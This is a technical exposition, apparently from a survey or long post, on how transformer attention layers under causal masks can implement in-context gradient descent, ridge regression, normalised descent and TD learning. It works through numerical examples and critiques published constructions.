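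The network $u v x$, with trainable $u$ and $v$ and one example $(1, 1)$, shows how this happens. At $u = v = 0$ the gradient is zero, so exact gradient descent never moves. If an approximation error makes $u$ and $v$ slightly positive and equal, each step with $\eta = 0.2$ multiplies them by about 1.2 while they are small. After 20 such steps, the error is about 38 times as large. The error helps here by moving the network away from a bad starting point, but the transformer no longer follows the path of exact gradient descent.

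### The decoder version

A decoder receives alternating tokens, so it first applies Bai and colleagues' two-layer format conversion, whose correctness they prove. To receive its input, the token of a label must attend only to tokens with the same example index. If $u$ is the difference between two indices, three heads can compute

$$\max(0, u + 1) - 2\max(0, u) + \max(0, u - 1),$$

which is 1 for $u = 0$ and 0 for every other whole number. The attention also divides by the number of positions read, so the weight on any one token would shrink towards the end of the prompt. To cancel this, the heads multiply their scores by the example index. They should do so only at label tokens, which requires the product of the index and the flag, and the first of the two layers computes that product.

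The flag is 1 on the label tokens, which now contain complete examples, and 0 on the input tokens. The penalty that excluded the query in the encoder now excludes every input token, so the layer treats only the label tokens as examples.

Bai and colleagues briefly describe the construction for gradient descent itself, without proving it. They say that slightly changing the parameters makes the construction work in a decoder, with the weight vector in the last token. They add that a small change to the mask's normalisation lets every input token run gradient descent on the examples before it. An input token that follows $j$ examples attends to $2j + 1$ tokens, including itself, so dividing by $2j + 1$ would make the step size depend on $j$. Dividing by $2j$ gives every position the same step size, because the weights can absorb the constant factor of two.

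With $\eta = 0.2$, the weight vectors in the running example are:

| After layer | Token of $x_1$ (no examples before it) | Token of $x_2$ (one example) | Query token (two examples) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.464 | 1.225 |
| Limit | 0 | 3 | 1.4 |

The last column is full-batch gradient descent on both examples, despite the mask. With full attention, all tokens hold copies of the same weight vector. The mask replaces these copies with separate runs of gradient descent, one for each prefix of the prompt. This suits Garg and colleagues' training task, which is to predict every label from the examples before it.

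Each position starts from zero and never receives the previous position's weight vector, so none of this is online gradient descent. Listing $(2, 2)$ before $(1, 3)$ would leave the last column unchanged.

### Why the mask is harmless here

The keys and values in this construction contain only the raw inputs and labels, which no gradient layer changes. The query uses only the numbers 1 and 3 from the token of $(1, 3)$, so it doesn't matter that this token can't attend to $(2, 2)$. In every layer, the query reads the same numbers again and computes the residual with its own current weight vector, so the tokens of the early examples never need that vector.

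ReLU attention isn't essential to this. For squared error, plain linear attention works too, and the derivation is short. Give each token slots for an example's input and label, a query input, a weight vector and the constant 1:

$$\text{example } j:\ (x_j,\ y_j,\ 0,\ 0,\ 1), \qquad \text{query}:\ (0,\ 0,\ x_{\text{query}},\ w,\ 1).$$

Now choose the matrices as follows:

1. $Q$ reads the weight vector and the constant, and outputs $(w, -1)$.
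2. $K$ reads the example slots and outputs $(x_j, y_j)$. The score is $w \cdot x_j - y_j$, the residual with its sign reversed.
3. $V$ outputs $x_j$.
4. $P$ multiplies the sum by $-\eta/n$ and writes it into the slots of $w$.

The residual connection adds the result to the old weight vector, so the query token computes

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (y_j - w \cdot x_j)\,x_j .$$

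This is exactly a full-batch step, and repeating the layer repeats the step. The query's example slots are empty, so its key and value are zero, and it adds nothing to the update when an ordinary causal mask lets it attend to itself. The example tokens also update their own weight slots, each from a shorter prefix, but $K$ and $V$ do not depend on those slots. Another linear attention layer then computes the prediction by multiplying $w$ by $x_{\text{query}}$, using a value that is nonzero only at the query token.

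Von Oswald and colleagues' layer also uses linear attention, so we can compare the two constructions under the same mask. Only the place where they store their progress differs:

| Layer | Residual of (1, 3) that the query uses, if tokens store residuals | The same, if the query stores $w$ | Prediction after the layer, if tokens store residuals | The same, if the query stores $w$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
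| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 2.43 | 1.95 | 1.30 | 1.225 |
| Limit | 0 | 1.6 | 1 | 1.40 |

In the second layer, the query position has both the slope of 0.7 and the example, so it can compute the correct residual of 2.3.

Two parts of the encoder construction need to change for a decoder, because they read the weight vectors of other tokens. The last layer uses the query input as its query vector and the stored $w$ of every token as a key, then averages the products. This average is the right prediction under full attention, where all the keys are the same, but under a causal mask it mixes predictions from different prefixes. The penalty head for ridge regression has the same problem, since it averages $-\eta\lambda w$ over all the tokens. The feed-forward network could apply the penalty instead, because it acts on each position separately and uses only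 that token's weight vector.

The answer is less certain for networks with a hidden layer. The gradient for one hidden unit depends on the error in the network's output, and that output is a sum over all the hidden units. Bai and colleagues use two transformer layers per step. If one of these layers wrote the output for $x_j$ into the token of example $j$, it would have to use the weights stored there, which under a mask come from a shorter prefix. The query would then read errors computed with the wrong weights, just as it does when tokens store residuals. Bai and colleagues say that all their basic constructions extend to decoders, but the fact that inputs and labels stay unchanged isn't enough to justify the claim for this one.

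### A full proof for ridge regression

A few months later, *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2023) supplied the missing proof for ridge regression. It constructs a decoder that approximates the ridge regression prediction at every input token, using only the examples before that token. Guo, Hu and colleagues, who include four of the five researchers who wrote Bai and colleagues' paper, describe this as the first efficient construction of its kind that they know of.

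The central result is their Proposition B.4. It states that one masked ReLU attention layer with three heads can take a gradient step at all the input tokens at once:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta_i\, \nabla L_{i-1}(w_i), \qquad \eta_i = \frac{i-1}{2i-1}\,\eta .$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight vector in the token of $x_i$, and $L_{i-1}$ is the empirical risk on the first $i - 1$ examples plus the ridge penalty. The label tokens don't change. Guo and colleagues divide by the number of positions read, as is usual, so the step size depends on the position. From the second input on, the step size is between a third and a half of $\eta$. The variation affects how fast each position converges but not the solution it converges to. In the running example, setting $\eta = 0.5$ would give the step of 0.2 at the query.

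Guo and colleagues use positions instead of a flag to decide which examples count. Their method relies on a pair of heads that compute

$$\max(0,\ u + M) - \max(0,\ M).$$

This equals $u$ when $M$ is at least $|u|$, and 0 when $M$ is at most $-|u|$. The heads set $M = R(3i - 3j - 1)$, which is positive for every earlier example and negative for the position's own input, where $j = i$, so only the earlier examples affect the gradient. The network takes half of each prediction $w_i \cdot x_j$ from the input token of example $j$, and the other half, minus the label, from that example's label token.

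They also shorten the format conversion from two layers to one head in one layer. At position $k$, the score for position $l$ is

$$k\,\bigl(1 - (k - l - 1)^2\bigr).$$

The score equals $k$ for the token just before position $k$ and is zero or negative for every other token. The ReLU removes the negative scores, and dividing by $k$ gives the preceding token a weight of exactly 1. The copy is therefore exact, whereas Akyürek and colleagues' softmax copy is approximate. The exact copy requires each token to include its position number and the square and cube of that number.

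For the final prediction, two more heads make each input token attend to itself and multiply its weight vector by its input. This replaces the average that Bai and colleagues' last layer takes over all the tokens.

The ridge penalty also gives gradient descent a guaranteed convergence rate at every position, including those with only one or two examples. Early positions have fewer examples than the input has dimensions, so the unpenalised risk is flat in some directions and has no unique minimiser. The penalty adds a curvature of $\lambda$ in every direction. The full theorem also covers labels that are linear in features a fixed neural network computes from the input. The lower layers compute these features and copy them into the label tokens, and the upper layers run ridge regression on them. Guo and colleagues note that other losses, such as the logistic loss, should work the same way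 with more heads.

An estimate after every observation is useful when a system has to act before it has seen all the data. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) constructs a transformer that approximates a ridge estimate at each time step. The transformer then scores each available action by its predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, as in LinUCB, a standard decision algorithm.

### How this fits with "not optimal"

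Ding and colleagues prove that a masked stack of linear attention layers ends up at the solution of online gradient descent, while the construction above lets the same kind of stack run full-batch descent. The two results are consistent because Ding and colleagues' theorem applies to one particular choice of weights, or "under a certain parameter construction", as they note in their abstract. The theorem follows from combining the mask with weights that store residuals in the example tokens.

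Ding and colleagues' broader conclusion is too strong as a claim about what decoders can represent, because the constructions that store $w$ are counterexamples. They acknowledge that their update equations hold only for the structured linear case, but attribute the difference to the architecture, which they "believe extends to general transformers". On their test with 40 examples, the residual-storing stack levels off at an expected error of 0.40, while a decoder that stores $w$ would approach the least-squares solution and an error of zero.

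The belief may still be right about what training tends to produce. Ding and colleagues' trained decoders did worse than their full-attention counterparts on every synthetic task, and a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't change that result. Lack of space for a weight vector probably wasn't the cause, since their networks had 128 hidden units and $w$ takes up 16 numbers. Repeating a single layer doesn't force a network towards the online solution either, since the construction in Theorem 13 repeats one layer $L$ times. But the trained networks used softmax attention, and neither the ReLU nor the linear construction applies to that directly.

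## Does softmax attention change the answer?

Akyürek and colleagues' decoder has softmax attention, but uses it only to copy tokens. Getting softmax attention to compute the gradient itself is harder.

A gradient step from zero predicts $\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}})$, where the multipliers of the labels can have any sign and size. Softmax turns the same scores into positive weights that sum to one, so a head whose values are the labels returns a weighted average of them. In the running example, the labels are 3 and 2, and the average is 2.27 for a query of 1 and 2.73 for a query of −1. The gradient step with $\eta = 0.2$ gives 0.7 and −0.7 for the same queries. Because both averages are positive, multiplying them by the same constant cannot produce these two predictions.

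### Small scores and pairs of heads

Softmax is nearly linear when its scores are small, because $e^s \approx 1 + s$ for small $s$. Let the score of example $i$ be $\gamma s_i$, where $s_i = x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}}$ and $\gamma$ is a small number in the weights. Then

$$\frac{e^{\gamma s_i}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma s_k}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\bigl(1 + \gamma\,(s_i - \bar s)\bigr),$$

where $\bar s$ is the average of the $s_i$. The head returns the average label plus a small term that resembles a gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues propose a second head to remove the average. If it uses $-\gamma$ in place of $\gamma$ and the layer subtracts its output, the constant terms cancel. Multiplying the difference by $\eta/2\gamma$ leaves approximately

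$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i - \bar x)\cdot x_{\text{query}} .$$

In the experiments, one softmax head could not match a gradient step. Two heads did much better but still did not easily reach the same loss. Their learned matrices cancelled in roughly this way.

The mean input $\bar x$ comes from the softmax denominators, which von Oswald and colleagues treat as constants. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) keeps $\bar x$ and calls the result debiased gradient descent. For long prompts with inputs centred on zero, $\bar x$ is close to zero and the step is almost an ordinary gradient descent step. In the running example, where $\bar x$ is 1.5 and $\gamma = 0.1$, the two heads return 2.475 and 2.525, so the prediction is −0.05 instead of 0.7.

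He et al. trained single softmax layers from random weights on prompts of 40 noisy examples with five-dimensional Gaussian inputs. With two heads, the layer learned scores of about $\pm 0.13\, x_i \cdot x_{\text{query}}$ and multiplied the heads' outputs by about $\pm 3.5$. These values give a step size of $2 \cdot 3.5 \cdot 0.13 = 0.91$, close to the 0.88 that their theory predicts. A four-head layer learned the same predictor, with one positive head, two heads that split the negative contribution, and one head that contributed almost nothing.

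Their attention has a strict causal mask, so each position reads only earlier positions and not itself. With one layer and a prediction at the end, the mask does not affect the result. It would matter if stacked layers each rewrote the labels in the example tokens, because Ding and colleagues' problem with incomplete residuals would return.

### A softmax decoder that stores $w$

The linear-attention decoder of the previous section avoids that problem by keeping $w$ in the query token and reading unchanged examples. We can try the same with softmax. The query gives example $j$ the score $\gamma r_j$, where $r_j = y_j - w \cdot x_j$ is the residual, and reads $x_j$ as the value. A pair of heads with opposite signs then computes approximately

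$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (r_j - \bar r)\,x_j .$$

The error here comes from the average residual $\bar r$, not the causal mask. The updates stop when the residuals are uncorrelated with the inputs, which happens when $w$ equals the slope of a line fitted with an intercept. For the running example that line is $y = 4 - x$, so $w$ converges to −1.

A start token at the beginning of every prompt can repair this. Give it a value of zero and the same large score $C$ in both heads, so that it takes nearly all the attention. The two denominators are then almost equal to $e^C$, whatever the examples are, and the difference between the heads is close to

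$$2\gamma\, e^{-C} \sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j\, x_j .$$

The output matrix multiplies this by $\eta e^C / 2\gamma n$, which gives an ordinary full-batch step. Giannou and colleagues use a dominant score in a similar way to obtain products from softmax. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $C = 10$, the results for the running example are:

| Layer | $w$ after one step | Limit of $w$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact gradient step | 0.7 | 1.4 |
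| Two softmax heads | −0.05 | −1 |
| Two softmax heads and a start token | 0.707 | 1.401 |

Every position can read the start token, so this works in a decoder. The remaining error shrinks as $\gamma$ falls and $C$ rises, provided inputs and labels stay within known bounds. However, the heads now sum the examples instead of averaging them, so the weights have to suit the number of examples. Softmax without a start token adjusts to the length of the prompt.

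For losses other than squared error, *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) extends Bai and colleagues' result from ReLU to softmax attention. It proves that softmax attention can approximate truncated linear functions, uses these to approximate a general form of ReLU, and then shows that multi-head softmax attention can approximate gradient descent on convex losses. These heads would also work under a causal mask if each position stored its own $w$, as in Bai and colleagues' construction.

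*Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites two broader results on softmax transformers with fixed weights. Wu and colleagues prove that these transformers can simulate many steps of gradient descent on deep networks, and Hu and colleagues prove that a two-layer module can emulate algorithms specified in the prompt. Fixed weights don't imply a causal mask, so a decoder version of either result must also ensure that no example token needs parameters that depend on later examples.

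### Long prompts

Small scores are not the only case in which softmax becomes linear. Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, consider prompts whose tokens are independent draws from one distribution. As the prompt grows, the softmax average approaches an average over the whole distribution. If that distribution is Gaussian with mean $m$ and covariance $\Gamma$, a lemma by Castin and colleagues gives the limit for a query token $z$ exactly:

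$$V m + V\, \Gamma\, K^\top Q z .$$

This holds because multiplying a Gaussian density by $e^{a \cdot z'}$ and rescaling gives a Gaussian with the same covariance $\Gamma$ and a mean shifted by $\Gamma a$. Here $a = K^\top Q z$, so the weighted average moves linearly with the query even when the scores are large. If the tokens have mean zero, the constant term also vanishes and one head is enough.

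Regression prompts fit this description when the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and the labels are linear in them, because each pair $(x_i, y_i)$ is then jointly Gaussian for a given hidden vector. For a finite prompt of $n$ tokens, Boursier and Boyer bound the expected squared distance from the limit by

$$c_1\, \sigma^6\, \frac{\ln n}{n^{c_2/\sigma^2}} .$$

The bound requires independent tokens with mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with scale $\sigma \ge 1$. Its constants depend on the dimension and the attention matrices. The bound also holds for non-Gaussian tokens, but the limit may then not be linear. Under an extra condition on moments, similar bounds hold for the gradients that train the layer. The bound for the query-key matrix's gradient includes $(\ln n)^2$ and $\sigma^{12}$.

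A rough calculation shows why the exponent $c_2/\sigma^2$ can be small. If the scores are Gaussian with standard deviation $a$, the softmax average is about as noisy as a plain average over $n e^{-a^2}$ examples. This is 37% of the examples in the prompt for $a = 1$, but about one in 8,000 for $a = 3$.

Making the scores smaller does not solve this for a single head, because the layer then has to multiply the head's output by a larger number, which also amplifies random variation in the average label. In He and colleagues' approximation of the training loss for $d$-dimensional inputs, the best compromise for a single head on long prompts is a score scale of about $1/\sqrt d$. A pair of heads cancels the average label and can use scores close to zero, which by the same approximation reduces the noise variance by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. This fits their experiments, in which a single head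 learned a scale of 0.52, while a pair learned 0.13 and predicted better.

Boursier and Boyer also extend Zhang, Frei and Bartlett's training result from linear to softmax attention. From a suitable start, a softmax layer trained on long enough prompts comes within any chosen error of the best possible prediction. In their experiments, where training and test prompts had the same length, linear attention that divided by that length beat softmax at every length, though the gap narrowed as prompts grew. Experiments by He and colleagues gave the opposite ranking, but their test prompts were longer than their training prompts, which makes a linear layer that doesn't divide by prompt length take steps of the wrong size.

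Both analyses concern one layer, and Boursier and Boyer leave masking out. In a deeper network with a causal mask, the residual of the fifth example would never approach the long-prompt limit, because its position can read at most five examples however long the prompt is. Storing $w$ at the query solves this too. If the score is $u(y_j - w \cdot x_j)$ and the value is $x_j$, the lemma gives the output

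$$u\,\Sigma\,(w^* - w),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the inputs and $w^*$ is the hidden vector. This is a gradient step of size $u$ on the expected squared error. In this limit, a decoder with a single softmax head per layer can therefore run gradient descent without small scores or a start token.

### Attention as a kernel

So far, the exponential in softmax has been a source of error. Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, use it to fit functions that aren't linear. They replace the product $x_i \cdot x_j$ in von Oswald and colleagues' layer with a kernel $\mathcal K(x_i, x_j)$ (an inner product of feature vectors). The layers then change a whole function $f$, starting from zero:

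$$f(x) \leftarrow f(x) + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)\,\mathcal K(x, x_i) .$$

This is gradient descent in a space of functions. Each step adds a copy of the kernel for every example, scaled by that example's residual. With the kernel $x \cdot x'$, the method reduces to ordinary gradient descent on $w$. When the labels come from a Gaussian process (a random function whose values are jointly Gaussian) with the same kernel, Cheng and colleagues prove that the output approaches the best possible prediction as the number of layers grows.

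Softmax almost fits this scheme because its numerator $e^{x \cdot x'}$ is a kernel, but it also divides the update at $x$ by $\sum_j e^{x \cdot x_j}$. This gives every point $x$ its own step size, and the resulting weights are no longer symmetric in $x$ and $x'$, so softmax is not a kernel and the proofs don't cover it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments with labels from the exponential kernel, softmax did better than the unnormalised exponential with three layers and at least six examples. With more layers and only six examples, the exponential did better. They conjecture that softmax needs fewer steps but uses the data less efficiently.

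Their mask only prevents tokens from reading the query. The examples all read each other, and each stores its own residual $y_i - f(x_i)$, so the argument fails under a causal mask. The running example shows the effect on a softmax stack with a step size of 1:

| Layers | Prediction, full attention | Prediction, causal mask |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| 2 | 2.38 | 2.18 |
| Limit | 3 | 2.17 |

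The query has the same input as the first example, whose label is 3. With full attention, the query's prediction eventually reaches 3. Under the causal mask, the first example attends only to itself. Its residual drops to zero after one layer, and it contributes no correction to the query after that.

Moving the function into the query token requires a large token for this kernel. The exponential kernel corresponds to infinitely many features, so no finite vector $w$ represents every such $f$ exactly. A decoder could store one coefficient per example, but the token would then have to grow with the prompt. It could also truncate the exponential's series and store a weight for each remaining feature, but even stopping at degree three takes 1,771 numbers for 20-dimensional inputs.

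In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) apply the kernel view to classification. Their inputs are unit vectors, so $e^{x \cdot x'/\sigma^2}$ equals a Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma$ up to a constant factor. A softmax layer scores each class by summing the example labels, weighted by this kernel. They show that this is one step of kernel gradient descent from zero on the cross-entropy loss. The step size depends on the prompt and is smaller when many examples lie near the query.

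Positive attention weights are less of a problem in this task. Every prompt in the experiments contains equally many examples of each class, so the average label adds the same constant to every class score. The final softmax over the classes cancels that constant, and the average label therefore has no effect on the prediction.

When Dragutinović and colleagues trained such a layer on prompts with 100 examples and five classes, its predictions nearly matched those of the best adaptive kernel step. They then removed each of the layer's two advantages over linear attention in turn. A softmax layer with a fixed, poorly chosen kernel width did much worse. Kernel descent with a well-chosen width and a constant step size was about as accurate as the full softmax layer, but had a higher loss because it was less confident on easy prompts.

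They use no causal mask and note that adding one wouldn't matter. That is correct for their single gradient descent step from zero, but it doesn't show that a decoder can take a second step.

### Normalised gradient descent

There is one descent that softmax attention performs exactly. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, by Zhang and Cao, considers labels of $+1$ and $-1$ and stores each example as the single vector $z_i = y_i x_i$. A weight vector $\theta$ classifies example $i$ correctly if $\theta \cdot z_i$ is positive. The empirical risk with the exponential loss is

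$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\theta \cdot z_i}, \qquad \nabla L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\theta \cdot z_i}\, z_i .$$

Dividing the gradient by the risk cancels $1/n$ and leaves softmax weights:

$$-\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{-\theta \cdot z_i}}{\sum_k e^{-\theta \cdot z_k}}\; z_i .$$

The right side is the output of a softmax head that gives example $i$ the score $-\theta \cdot z_i$ and the value $z_i$, so examples that $\theta$ classifies badly get the most attention. The layer multiplies this output by a step size $\alpha$ and adds it to $\theta$, which is a full-batch step of normalised gradient descent. The step is exact because the exponential loss always puts positive weights on the $z_i$.

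Since $\nabla L / L$ is the gradient of $\log L$, the layer runs ordinary gradient descent on the logarithm of the risk. For example, inputs 2 and −1 with labels $+1$ and $-1$ give $z_1 = 2$ and $z_2 = 1$. Starting from zero with $\alpha = 0.2$, the first step is 0.3 with or without normalisation, because $L(0) = 1$. The risk then falls to 0.64, so the second step is 0.285 with normalisation and 0.184 without. Plain descent keeps slowing down as the fit improves. Zhang and Cao use this difference to show that the direction of $\theta$ approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest gap between the classes, with an error that falls roughly like one over the number of layers.

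The construction keeps $\theta$ in the last token and never changes the $z_i$, as a decoder requires. But the paper's mask only prevents tokens from attending to the last one. The example tokens still attend to each other, and each accumulates its own weight vector. Zhang and Cao allow two blocks of the query-key matrix to be arbitrary, and one of them can make the last token's scores depend on these vectors. With full attention, the vectors are the same for all example tokens, so they add the same amount to every score and softmax cancels it. Under a causal mask, the vectors differ and the scores would be wrong. Setting that block to zero fixes this, so the theorem then holds with causal masking among the examples.

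An ordinary causal mask also lets the last token read itself. Its example slots are empty, so with that block at zero it has a score of zero and a value of zero. It adds nothing to the sum but adds 1 to the denominator, and the step becomes

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta) + 1/n} .$$

This hardly matters while $L$ is much larger than $1/n$. When it is much smaller, the step behaves like a plain gradient step and loses the speed that normalisation provides. A strict causal mask, like the one He and colleagues use, avoids this.

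Zhang and Cao also train a single layer to see whether it finds these weights. Given a random starting vector $\theta_0$ of length one, the layer has to reproduce the result of one *plain* gradient step of size $\alpha$. They trained it with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, for 60 examples in 20 dimensions, 100 in 25 and 150 in 30, and generated 400 new datasets for every update. In all six runs, the loss fell close to zero. Only the two matrix blocks that the construction needs were clearly different from zero, and both were nearly multiples of the identity. The block that a causal mask would make harmful stayed close to zero.

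They conclude that the layer learned normalised descent from a teacher that used plain descent, and suggest that transformers may discover algorithms different from the ones they imitate. A simpler explanation is that a softmax head of this form can't avoid dividing by the risk. In the training data, the risk at $\theta_0$ is nearly the same for every prompt, about $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ for inputs of variance $\sigma^2$, so the two kinds of step differ by little more than a constant factor. The layer compensates for this factor with a learned step size of about $\alpha e^{\sigma^2/2}$. The difference between the algorithms shows only when the trained layer is applied repeatedly. Zhang and Cao did this on prompts with other input distributions, and the outputs followed normalised descent closely and found the true classifier faster than plain descent.

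### Learning values from rewards

Xie and colleagues apply softmax attention to reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. The prompt lists the states $S_0, S_1, \ldots, S_n$ and rewards $R_1, \ldots, R_n$ produced by a fixed policy. The task is to estimate the value $v(s)$ of a state $s$, the expected total of future rewards, where a reward $k$ steps further away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$ for a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1.

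A standard method is temporal-difference (TD) learning. It compares the estimate for one state with the reward that followed plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

$$\delta_k = R_k + \gamma\, v(S_k) - v(S_{k-1}) .$$

This error plays the role of the residual, but the target $R_k + \gamma v(S_k)$ changes as the estimates change, so TD learning is not gradient descent on a fixed empirical risk. In Xie and colleagues' construction, each layer updates the estimate for every state in the prompt by a softmax-weighted average of the errors:

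$$v(S_j) \leftarrow v(S_j) + \sum_{k=1}^{n} \delta_k\, \frac{e^{x(S_{k-1}) \cdot x(S_j)}}{\sum_m e^{x(S_{m-1}) \cdot x(S_j)}},$$

where $x(s)$ is the feature vector of state $s$. The weights need not be signed, since the errors carry the sign. Xie and colleagues prove that the estimates converge as depth and prompt length grow, on the condition that each state puts more than $(1+\gamma)/2$ of its attention on its own occurrences. For $\gamma = 0.9$ that means more than 95%.

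The mask again only prevents tokens from reading the query. This construction needs full attention because it uses information from later tokens, which a causal mask would block. Every layer uses the whole sequence to update the value estimate stored in each token. The second head also moves estimates backwards, because the token for $S_{k-1}$ needs the value of $S_k$, which is in the next token.

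A decoder can still do TD learning if it changes what it stores. Suppose that the value estimate is linear in the features, $v(s) = w \cdot x(s)$. The network first copies $x(S_{k-1})$ and $R_k$ forward to the token of $S_k$, which then contains the complete transition. The last token keeps $w$ and computes every error as

$$\delta_k = R_k + w \cdot \bigl(\gamma\, x(S_k) - x(S_{k-1})\bigr) .$$

This is linear in $w$, like a regression residual, so a pair of softmax heads with a start token can approximate the update that adds a multiple of $\sum_k \delta_k\, x(S_{k-1})$ to $w$. This update is ordinary linear TD learning on the whole sequence, without the softmax weighting between similar states.

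## What if the prompt is a plain sequence instead of labelled pairs?

Ordinary text doesn't come as labelled pairs. A language model processes a stream of tokens $x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots$ and has to predict each one from those before it. The stream still contains a regression problem if we treat every token as the label of its predecessor. Suppose that a hidden matrix $W^*$ generates the sequence by the rule $x_{t+1} = W^* x_t$. At position $t$, a model can look for the matrix $W$ that minimises

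$$L_t(W) = \frac12 \sum_{s=1}^{t-1} \lVert x_{s+1} - W x_s \rVert^2$$

and predict $W x_t$ as the next token.

The labels are now vectors, so the small model is a matrix instead of a weight vector. Each token is the label for the token before it and the input for predicting the token after it. Each new token therefore adds a pair, and every position has its own loss. The loss at position 10 uses nine pairs, none of which includes a later token, so the causal mask doesn't hide any of them.

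A few-shot prompt fits this scheme badly. Written as a plain sequence, the running example is 1, 3, 2, 2, 1, and pairing each number with the next gives $(1,3), (3,2), (2,2), (2,1)$. The second and fourth pairs are spurious because they treat a label as an input. Least squares on all four pairs gives a slope of $15/18 = 0.83$, whereas the two real pairs give 1.4.

### One gradient step at every position

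Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, adapt the linear attention layer of 2022 to this problem. Their Proposition 1 assumes tokens with three parts, $(W_0 x_t,\ x_t,\ x_{t-1})$. The first part is a prediction from a starting matrix $W_0$, and the other two are the current and previous elements of the sequence. One causally masked layer then does the following at position $t$:

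1. The key of position $s$ is $x_{s-1}$ and the query vector is $x_t$, so the score is $x_{s-1} \cdot x_t$.
2. The value of position $s$ is $x_s - W_0 x_{s-1}$, the residual of that pair under the starting matrix.
3. The layer adds up the values times their scores, multiplies the sum by $\eta$ and adds it to the first part of the token.

The first part becomes $\bigl(W_0 - \eta \nabla L_t(W_0)\bigr)\, x_t$, which is the prediction after one full-batch step on $L_t$. All positions compute their steps in parallel, each on its own loss. In this construction a position has to attend to itself, because its token holds the newest pair, $(x_{t-1}, x_t)$. This doesn't reveal the target, $x_{t+1}$, which first appears in the next token.

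A raw sequence has only one element per token, so an earlier layer must first copy $x_{t-1}$ into the token of $x_t$.

### Changing the query instead of the weights

Stacking this layer runs into the problem that Ding and colleagues analysed, because later layers would combine predictions that different positions computed from different prefixes. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues therefore use extra layers for something else. With a small ridge penalty of strength $1/\lambda$, the best prediction at position $t$ is

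$$\Bigl(\sum_{s<t} x_{s+1} x_s^\top\Bigr)\,\Bigl(A_t + \tfrac1\lambda I\Bigr)^{-1} x_t, \qquad A_t = \sum_{s<t} x_s x_s^\top .$$

The usual approach computes the matrix first and then applies it to $x_t$. Proposition 2 works from the right. Its layers compute an approximation $q$ to $(A_t + \frac1\lambda I)^{-1} x_t$, and a final layer takes a single gradient step from zero with $q$ in place of $x_t$. To find $q$, the network repeats

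$$q \leftarrow q + \alpha\,\Bigl(x_t - A_t\, q - \tfrac1\lambda q\Bigr).$$

The product $A_t q = \sum_s x_s\,(x_s \cdot q)$ is a linear attention sum whose keys and values are both the raw inputs. Only $q$ changes from layer to layer, and no other position uses it, so the causal mask is harmless for the same reason as in the decoder version of Bai and colleagues' construction.

The two methods are closely related. If $q$ starts at zero, the predictions after each repetition are exactly those of full-batch gradient descent from $W = 0$. For the labelled pairs of the running example, $A = 5$ and $\sum_i y_i x_i = 7$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and no penalty, $q$ goes through 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175 on its way to 0.2. Multiplying by 7 gives 0.7, 1.05, 1.225 and 1.4, the same values as gradient descent. A decoder can thus run full-batch descent without storing residuals or weights. This saves storage when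 the labels are vectors, since $q$ takes $d$ numbers and $W$ takes $d^2$. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues start from $q = x_t$ instead, and add a momentum term that speeds up convergence.

### What training produces on synthetic sequences

Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimiser in 2019 for an optimiser that training creates inside a model, as distinct from the base optimiser that trains the model. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues looked for one in networks trained only to predict the next element of a sequence. They generated each noisy training sequence from a new random orthogonal matrix, so the networks could not memorise the dynamics. In one harder version of the task, the network received only a projection of the system's state. In another, the state passed through a random neural network at each step.

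The most direct evidence comes from a single layer of linear attention whose input tokens already contained both the current and previous elements. Its loss converged to that of one gradient step with a tuned step size and starting matrix, and its weights had the block pattern of Proposition 1.

A six-layer model is harder to interpret. The trained weight matrices were nearly block-diagonal, so 16 numbers per head could replace 3,200 parameters with almost no loss in accuracy. But the resulting formula was too complicated to match to a known algorithm, so von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues used linear probes, which test whether a linear map can recover a quantity from a layer's activations. Both the next element and the transformed input $(A_t + \frac1\lambda I)^{-1} x_t$ became easier to recover in deeper layers and with longer context. This suggests that the network improves its prediction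 and corrects for curvature at the same time.

They then trained standard GPT-2-style networks with softmax attention, feed-forward layers and raw one-element tokens. In a seven-layer network, the first layer attended almost entirely to the current and previous positions, and a probe at position 50 could recover element 49 nearly perfectly. When the network received only a projection of the state, the probe could recover the previous four elements. This fits the theory, because one observation no longer determines the next. From the second layer on, softmax attention behaved almost linearly. Replacing one of these layers with linear attention trained to imitate it barely changed the loss, provided the inputs had enough dimensions.

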